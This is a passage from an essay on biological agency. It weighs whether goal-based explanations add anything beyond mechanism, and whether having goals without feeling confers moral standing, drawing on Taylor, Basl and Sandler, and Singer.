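The science writer Philip Ball argues in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that DiFrisco and Gawne chose too broad a target. Ball agrees that anyone who claims agency cannot be explained by mechanism and selection needs very strong evidence. But a survey for the John Templeton Foundation (2023) had already treated agency as a biological phenomenon like immunity or metabolism, which scientists can study without rejecting standard evolutionary theory.

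A more practical defence is that thinking about goals suggests experiments. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find that goal-based explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can help researchers form hypotheses, although they risk leaving things out. Pezzulo and Levin give examples of such work. When researchers exposed flatworms to barium, the worms' heads quickly degenerated, but they then grew new heads that could function in barium. The new heads differed in the activity of only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. In newts with abnormally large cells, fewer cells formed each kidney tubule, and in the most extreme case a single cell bent round to make the tube.

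Someone who assumes that the newt's cells are working towards a tubule of a certain size will naturally try changing the size of the cells. In the flatworms, the same assumption leads them to ask how the tissue arrived at the right few genes for a poison that its ancestors had presumably never met. These are good questions, but a biologist who had never heard of agency could ask what mechanism regulates the size of a tubule, and would do the same experiments.

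The defence therefore shows that talk of goals can help people think of experiments. It doesn't yet meet DiFrisco and Gawne's challenge to show that the idea of agency can do something for biology that existing explanations can't do better. López-Díaz and Gershenson's tests come closest to meeting it. They propose breaking a constraint and checking whether the system's own processes restore it, which is a test a system could clearly fail. But such a test would detect self-repair, and researchers could report the result as self-repair without calling the system an agent. Calling the tree of beads an agent also adds nothing to a prediction based on the forces between the beads.

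### Can goals matter morally without feeling?

Some philosophers think that having goals gives a thing interests that others should take into account. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism is a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activities are directed at its own survival and well-being. On his view, one can harm a tree even if it feels nothing. Taylor excluded ordinary machines because their purposes come from the people who make them.

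Basl and Sandler (2013), in *The good of non-sentient entities*, find it hard to draw a line between organisms and artefacts. They argue that organisms without feelings have a good of their own because natural selection gave their parts functions. An engineered microbe is partly an artefact, but it would be odd to deny that it has a good when a natural microbe has one. If design can give parts functions as selection does, however, ordinary artefacts also have a good of their own, and Basl and Sandler accept this consequence.

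On their view, a thermostat has a good and the tree of beads apparently doesn't, since neither selection nor design gave the tree the function of finding energy. On an account based on self-maintenance, the tree would have a stronger claim to a good than the thermostat. Anyone who wants to base moral status on goals must first decide which account of goals is right.

Showing that something has a good also doesn't show that it deserves moral concern. Taylor recognised this and argued separately that organisms have inherent worth. Peter Singer rejects the whole approach in *Animal Liberation* (1975), arguing that a thing must be able to suffer or enjoy something to have interests at all. In his example, a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does it no wrong, because nothing he does could affect its welfare.

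A defender of Taylor can answer, as Bedau would, that drought really is bad for a plant. Those who think moral standing requires sentience can agree and add that rust is bad for a car in much the same sense. In their view, both statements describe what a thing needs to keep working, and neither gives us a reason to help it for its own sake. If they are right, a protocell could meet every condition for agency without having moral standing.
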